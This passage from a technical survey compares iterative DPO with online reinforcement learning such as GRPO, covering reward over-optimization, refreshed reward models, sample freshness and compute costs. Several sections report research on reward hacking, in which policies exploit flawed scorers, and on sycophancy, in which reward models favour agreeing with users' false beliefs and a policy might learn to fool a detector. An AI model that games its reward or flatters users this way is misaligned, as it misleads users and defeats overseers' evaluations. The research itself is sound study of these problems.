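Training improved the usual accuracy score by 15 points, but the model nearly lost its ability to solve the hard question, so that question would rarely yield a pair in the next round.

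Qin and colleagues did not find such a large decline. Over six rounds, accuracy with one sample rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, while accuracy with 50 samples stayed about level. They conclude that the loop mainly makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach. The GSM8K result is weak evidence for this because a score near 97% can hardly rise. The MATH result is more informative because about 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 50 attempts.

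### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization means that training keeps raising a score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall. Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a simulation. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and labels the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. The policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model's scores show whether quality improves or falls.

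DPO has no separate reward model during training, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with three losses and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the policy moved away from the reference, win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, the best results came after about a quarter of one pass through the data. A curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well:

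$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a hump more than this particular formula.

The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, and the largest did so less. IPO, the loss with a fixed target for the margin, was the most stable. Correcting for length did not remove the rise and fall in quality and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that training can exploit.

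These experiments used a fixed dataset, so probability could drift to odd text without affecting the loss. Iterative DPO partly corrects this by training on fresh samples, but it leaves the errors that the scorer rewards.

Liu and colleagues' unpenalized loop is an example of this with a fixed external scorer. By the third round, it had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in the comparison, but its MT-Bench score had dropped to 6.41 from the starting model's 6.59.

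### Rewarding agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, is harder to spot than length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

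Best-versus-worst pairing can magnify a scorer's error. Suppose the policy agrees with a false claim in 20% of its responses, and the scorer rates every agreeing response above every correction. With four samples per prompt, the chosen response agrees 59% of the time and the rejected one only 0.16% of the time. If the scorer rated corrections higher, these figures would swap.

Shapira and colleagues confirmed both directions by picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and decreased on the others. They did not train a policy on repeated preference pairs, so the experiment tests only the selection step.

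Whether preference training makes a finished model more sycophantic depends on the recipe. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) let models answer multiple-choice questions and challenged correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Tülu 3 changed its correct answers less often after DPO than before, while OLMo-2, another open model, changed them more often. Both models had already developed this tendency during supervised fine-tuning.

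Yao and colleagues also found that post-training made models much more confident in their initial answers. A suggestion in the prompt then changed fewer answers, even when it shifted the model's probabilities as much as before. Fewer changed answers can therefore reflect a narrower distribution instead of better judgment.

For the scorer, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of responses that agree with a false claim. In the notation used for DPO, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy on a prompt is

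$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\},$$

with both averages taken over the starting policy's responses. If every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every correction scores 1.0, the penalty is 0.2. They cite earlier work in which a penalty of this general kind reduced sycophancy, but they did not train a model with their own version. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, which the policy could learn to fool in turn.

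### What helps against an exploited scorer

Refreshing the reward model has the most direct support. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses and trained a new proxy on them. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances, although some over-optimization remained and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

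Training each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked best. Using only the newest preferences, or a mixed sample of the same size, helped less, which suggests that much of the advantage probably comes from having more data. This approach requires new labels every round, whereas a loop with a fixed scorer does not.

The evidence for combining several scorers is weaker. Wolf and colleagues averaged the rewards from all the proxy reward models so far and found no significant gain over using the newest one alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging or taking the lowest reward worked much better, and nearly as well as pooling the data. As with self-judging, shared biases remain a limit, because averaging reward models that all favor long answers gives a score that still favors them.

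Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice of starting weights. When each round continued from the previous policy, runs that had over-optimized early never recovered, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Iterative DPO usually continues from the previous policy, so it may have the same problem, but these experiments used PPO with a very weak KL penalty and much smaller models.

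Early stopping can keep a good policy from getting worse, but it needs a signal for when to stop, and training statistics don't provide one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's quality and either its DPO loss or how accurately its log-ratios ranked the training pairs. The average score isn't a reliable signal either, because it keeps rising when the policy exploits the scorer.

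A held-out human check avoids both problems, though the evidence for it here is indirect. The simulations reveal the decline only because they include a judge that isn't used in training. Having people compare the new policy with the previous one on only 400 prompts is enough to detect a large drop, since a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, but not a slow decline of a point or two per round. Also comparing each policy with a fixed early checkpoint would make a slow decline easier to detect, because the small losses would add up over the rounds.

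## Comparison with online reinforcement learning

In a round of Iterative DPO, the policy generates thousands of responses before training begins. In online reinforcement learning, it generates a small batch, trains on that batch, and generates the next one with its updated weights. GRPO is the closest online counterpart to best-versus-worst pairing because it also samples several responses to a prompt and learns from how they compare. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

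### Eight responses under both methods

A GRPO update has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. **Score.** A reward model or an answer check gives each response a number.
3. **Standardize.** The method subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
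4. **Update.** Training raises the log-probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

In symbols, a response with score $r_i$ in a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

PPO trains a separate network to estimate future reward, while GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Like PPO, GRPO clips its updates, so the loss stops pushing a token's probability in the favored direction once it has moved that way by more than a set fraction since the policy sampled the token. A KL penalty usually keeps the policy near a reference model.

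Suppose a reward model scores eight responses to one prompt, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table compares GRPO's advantages with the weights that best-versus-worst DPO gives the same responses at the start of a round. Only the relative sizes within a column matter, because the two methods scale their weights by different constants.

| Response | Score | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
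| A | 3 | +1.67 | +0.5 |
| B | 2 | +1.00 | 0 |
| C | 1 | +0.33 | 0 |
| D | 1 | +0.33 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| F | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| G | −1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| H | −2 | −1.67 | −0.5 |

GRPO trains on all eight responses. Ignoring signs, A and H carry half of the total weight, and the six responses that DPO discards carry the other half.

GRPO also takes into account the size of the gaps between scores. If A scored 9 instead of 3, DPO would form the same pair with the same weight. Under GRPO, A's advantage would rise to 2.46 and B's would fall to 0.24. C and D would drop to −0.08, so training would now make them slightly less likely. One inflated score can therefore change the advantage of every other response in the group.

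Standard GRPO keeps only the relative sizes of the gaps, though. If all eight scores were a hundred times closer together, dividing by the standard deviation would give the same advantages, so a group of near-ties counts as much as a group with clear differences. DPO has the same weakness. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so near-ties have little effect.

With an answer check, every score is 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the update for that prompt, before clipping and the KL penalty, is exactly

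$$\sigma\left(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. The table gives the values for groups of eight.

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
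| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

Rare correct answers and rare mistakes both get a strong push. A single DPO pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in all four rows. Neither method learns from a group whose responses all have the same score. Bay and Yearick estimate that such groups would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

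### How close GRPO is to DPO

The difference between the two average gradients equals the average gradient difference over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. With two correct responses and six incorrect ones, GRPO therefore averages over 12 pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective in this form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the GRPO and DPO gradients combine the same pair differences and vary only in the positive weights on those differences. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and ignores clipping.

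The GRPO update can be rearranged in a similar way for graded scores, where GRPO weights each pair of responses by the difference between their scores. In the example above, 26 of the 28 pairs have different scores and so contribute to the update, while best-versus-worst DPO uses only one pair.

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reduce the group to two responses. If one is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1; otherwise both are 0. This is close to DPO with a fresh pair at every step. They report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. In their view, a group helps mainly by providing contrasts between responses, and less by giving an accurate estimate of the average reward.

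Smaller groups shift weight away from hard questions. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, two samples differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and $\sigma$ is then 0.5, so the average weight for groups of two is $p(1-p)$. For very large groups, the average weight approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question the policy solves 5% of the time gets 19% as much weight as one it solves half the time with groups of two, and 44% as much with very large groups.

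*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) argues that GRPO is provably different from DPO because the weight of a pair depends on the other responses in its group. Among the eight responses above, the advantages of B and C differ by 0.67 when A scores 3 but by 0.32 when A scores 9, although neither B nor C has changed.

The two positions are compatible, because positive weights on the pairs can change the direction of an update. Suppose one pair would move two of the model's parameters by (3, 1) and another would move them by (−2, 1). With equal weights, the pairs give (1, 2). If the second has three times the weight, they give (−3, 4), which moves the first parameter the other way. DPO's weights also shrink as a pair's margin grows, whereas GRPO's depend on the scores in the group. The algebra explains why both methods can learn from the same contrasts, but experiments are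 needed to find out whether they train equally good models.

### What the pair method gains

The DPO loss does not depend on which model wrote the responses or when, so an engineer can generate and score a large batch on one set of machines, then run the training on another. The training step also handles only two responses per prompt, which reduces its memory use, and it needs no advantage estimates.

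GRPO usually alternates strictly between generating and training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that PPO's theoretical justification for reusing slightly old samples doesn't carry over to GRPO, which gives a whole response a single advantage. But Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that this kind of update can also work with samples from an older policy if training limits the size of the updates and controls which data it uses. Tolerance for old samples may therefore favor DPO less than it seems to.

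### How fresh the samples must be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. Their synchronization interval $s$ is the number of updates between these refreshes. Training is online when $s = 1$, offline when $s = \infty$ (the starting model writes all the responses), and what they call semi-online for any value in between.

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate runs for mathematics and open-ended requests. The mathematics questions came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition-style problems, and a program checked the answers. Each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses.

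The first three columns of the table give accuracy in percent. The last two give the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
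| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The semi-online, online and GRPO runs scored within two points of one another on MATH-500, where the standard errors were a little over one point, and offline DPO scored clearly lower.

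Training on fresh responses also worked better on open-ended tasks, by a much wider margin, but the results don't settle whether DPO or GRPO is better. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO beat GRPO by 83.1 to 75.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 60.1 to 55.0 on Arena-Hard. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o also gave the semi-online model with $s = 10$ a much lower Arena-Hard score than the online one, while the older judge rated them about equally.

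An interval of 100 updates is shorter than a typical round of Iterative DPO. The mathematics runs used 64 prompts per update, so each interval covered 6,400 prompts. At that batch size, a round with 20,000 pairs would last about 310 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues tested no interval longer than 100 updates except never refreshing, so the experiment supports short rounds but doesn't show how quickly the benefit disappears as rounds get longer.

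The acceptable interval also depends on the task. Training at $s = 100$ was too unstable to use with the open-ended settings. Those runs used 32 prompts per update from a set of only 1,000, so 100 updates covered every prompt about three times. They also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the reference.

Two details of the setup may make fresh responses look more valuable than they are. In mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the responses, while the offline run kept it fixed, so the fixed reference may explain part of the offline run's worse results. The open-ended DPO runs all used a fixed reference, but they made about 48 passes through the same 1,000 prompts over 1,500 updates. The offline run trained on the same responses in every pass, although choosing the best checkpoint on separate prompts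 limited the harm.

### Whether the unused responses matter

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that averages the loss over every correct–incorrect pair in a group. In mathematics, this did about as well as using a single random pair. Adding the GRPO loss also made no substantial difference. With GRPO alone, raising the group size from 4 to 8 improved MATH-500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, but accuracy was 57.6% with a group size of 12.

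Discarding the extra samples therefore did little harm in this setting. But responses were scored only as right or wrong, so the test doesn't show what DPO loses by ignoring responses of intermediate quality. The comparison of online DPO with GRPO on open-ended requests comes closer to testing that, but the two judges disagreed.

The NLL term gave no benefit in these runs, although it was essential for Pang, Yuan and colleagues. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the log-probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall much in their training, so there was little for the term to correct. This suggests that the term corrects displacement when it occurs but is not otherwise needed.

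Fresh samples did not prevent the problems that build up over rounds. In mathematics, the policy's next-token distribution narrowed sharply in every run except the offline one, where the measurement used old responses and might have missed the narrowing. Also in mathematics, responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones when online DPO kept its reference model fixed. Responses grew longer in the open-ended runs.

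Optimizing for the reward model also damaged other skills. The online DPO model trained only on open-ended requests scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, far above the 43.5% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math problems and open-ended requests together gave 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.3% on MATH-500.

### Iterative DPO and reinforcement learning in mathematics

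In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a longer loop with published reinforcement learning models. They first tested a single round of DPO on several base models (models without chat training). They sampled eight solutions from the policy for each problem in the MATH training set and used answer checks or reward models to form the pairs. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

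| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Random correct and incorrect responses | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Best and worst by a step-grading reward model | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| The same, with high-scoring wrong answers as rejected responses | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

The choice of base model mattered far more than the choice of scorer. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 to 7 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, which first needed fine-tuning to write solutions in steps, gained at most about 1. Qwen2.5-7B already had the knowledge to solve most of these problems. Before DPO, at least one of its eight attempts was correct on 87.8% of MATH-500. DPO barely changed this share but raised accuracy with one attempt from 64.2% to between 73.6% and 75.8%.

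They then ran three rounds on Qwen2.5-7B while updating the reward model. In each round, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, labeled the steps in the current policy's solutions, and the reward model trained on those labels. Each round took about 7,500 labeling queries. The policy's average rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third, and the reward model got better at finding mistakes. Because the responses and the reward model both changed, the contribution of the new labels can't be determined from these results.

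The comparison with reinforcement learning is a separate experiment, with a different base model and no reward model. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH questions, pairing correct with incorrect answers. Progress nearly stopped after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last one. The baselines below started from the same model. The last column leaves out the competitions AMC23 and AIME24, which have only 40 and 30 questions.

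| | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 and AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.8 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 74.8 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| GRPO | 76.2 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero (PPO) | 78.0 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (PPO) | 80.4 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| PURE-VR (reinforcement learning) | 79.8 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 | 52.8 |

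Tu and colleagues conclude that Iterative DPO reaches the level of reinforcement learning. It does on the five-benchmark average, but much of its standing there comes from AMC23, where it answered 27 questions correctly, compared with 24 for the best reinforcement learning baseline in the table. On the three larger benchmarks, it matched GRPO and SimpleRL-Zero and was about 4 points behind the other two reinforcement learning models. All the reinforcement learning models beat it on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to its training data.

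The savings in compute are more convincing. Each of the six DPO rounds took 3 to 3.5 hours on four A800 GPUs, for a total of 72 to 84 GPU-hours. According to Tu and colleagues, PURE-VR used eight A100s for a day (192 GPU-hours) and SimpleRL-Zero used 32 H100s for a day and a half (1,152 GPU-hours). The hardware and software differ, so these totals don't measure the algorithms alone. The whole DPO loop can also run on a single 80 GB GPU in two or three days, so it is an option for some people who lack the hardware for the other two methods.

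Even so, Tu and colleagues don't recommend DPO for every scale. They say it lacks the exploration and sustained improvement needed for long training runs. Their results don't test this directly, but the early plateau is consistent with it. Both this study and the one on synchronization intervals used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the methods compare in the largest models.

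### In released models and agents

Developers of released models often use more than one of these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 through repeated preference rounds. Tülu 3 used both DPO and online reinforcement learning with answer checks, but its preference data relied on much larger models rather than a loop over the policy's own best and worst responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the official chat version of the model in the last experiment, was fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples and then trained by reinforcement learning with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. It averaged 47.5 on the same five benchmarks, about the same as the DPO model that started from 8,000 questions.

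Separating generation from training is most useful when each response takes a long time to score. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) because the policy could keep learning while long tasks finish. In *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*, Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026) apply Iterative DPO to the related problem of improving a large model that they can query but not train.

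A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is trained to write a short supplement to each task, such as a summary, a list of likely mistakes, or a pair of right and wrong answers. A large model then attempts the task with the supplement in its prompt. The supplement scores 1 if the large model succeeds and 0 if it fails.

After supervised training on successful supplements, the small model is trained for five rounds using DPO with an NLL term. It writes all the supplements itself, 20 per task in every round after the first. Each preference pair contrasts a successful supplement with a failed one. The table shows the large models' accuracy in percent without supplements and with supplements from the fifth round.

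| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 64.1 → 82.3 | 70.7 → 74.4 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 56.5 → 61.5 | 54.0 → 57.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 69.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.5 → 4.4 | 2.5 → 5.3 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 20.3 → 24.2 | 37.2 → 38.5 |

Cho and colleagues report an average relative gain of 21%, up from 10% after the first round. More than half of it comes from GPT-OSS-120B's result on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model gave about 12 more correct answers out of roughly 430. Without that result, the average is 11%. In absolute terms, the average gain across all ten results is about 4 percentage points, much of it from Claude's large improvement on Spider.

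The tasks are also simpler than the paper's title suggests. Each one asks for a single query, program or answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether best-versus-worst pairs can teach an agent which of many actions caused a failure. The supplements became less varied over the rounds. For Spider, most ended up as pairs of right and wrong answers, and for SuperGPQA, every supplement was a proposed answer.
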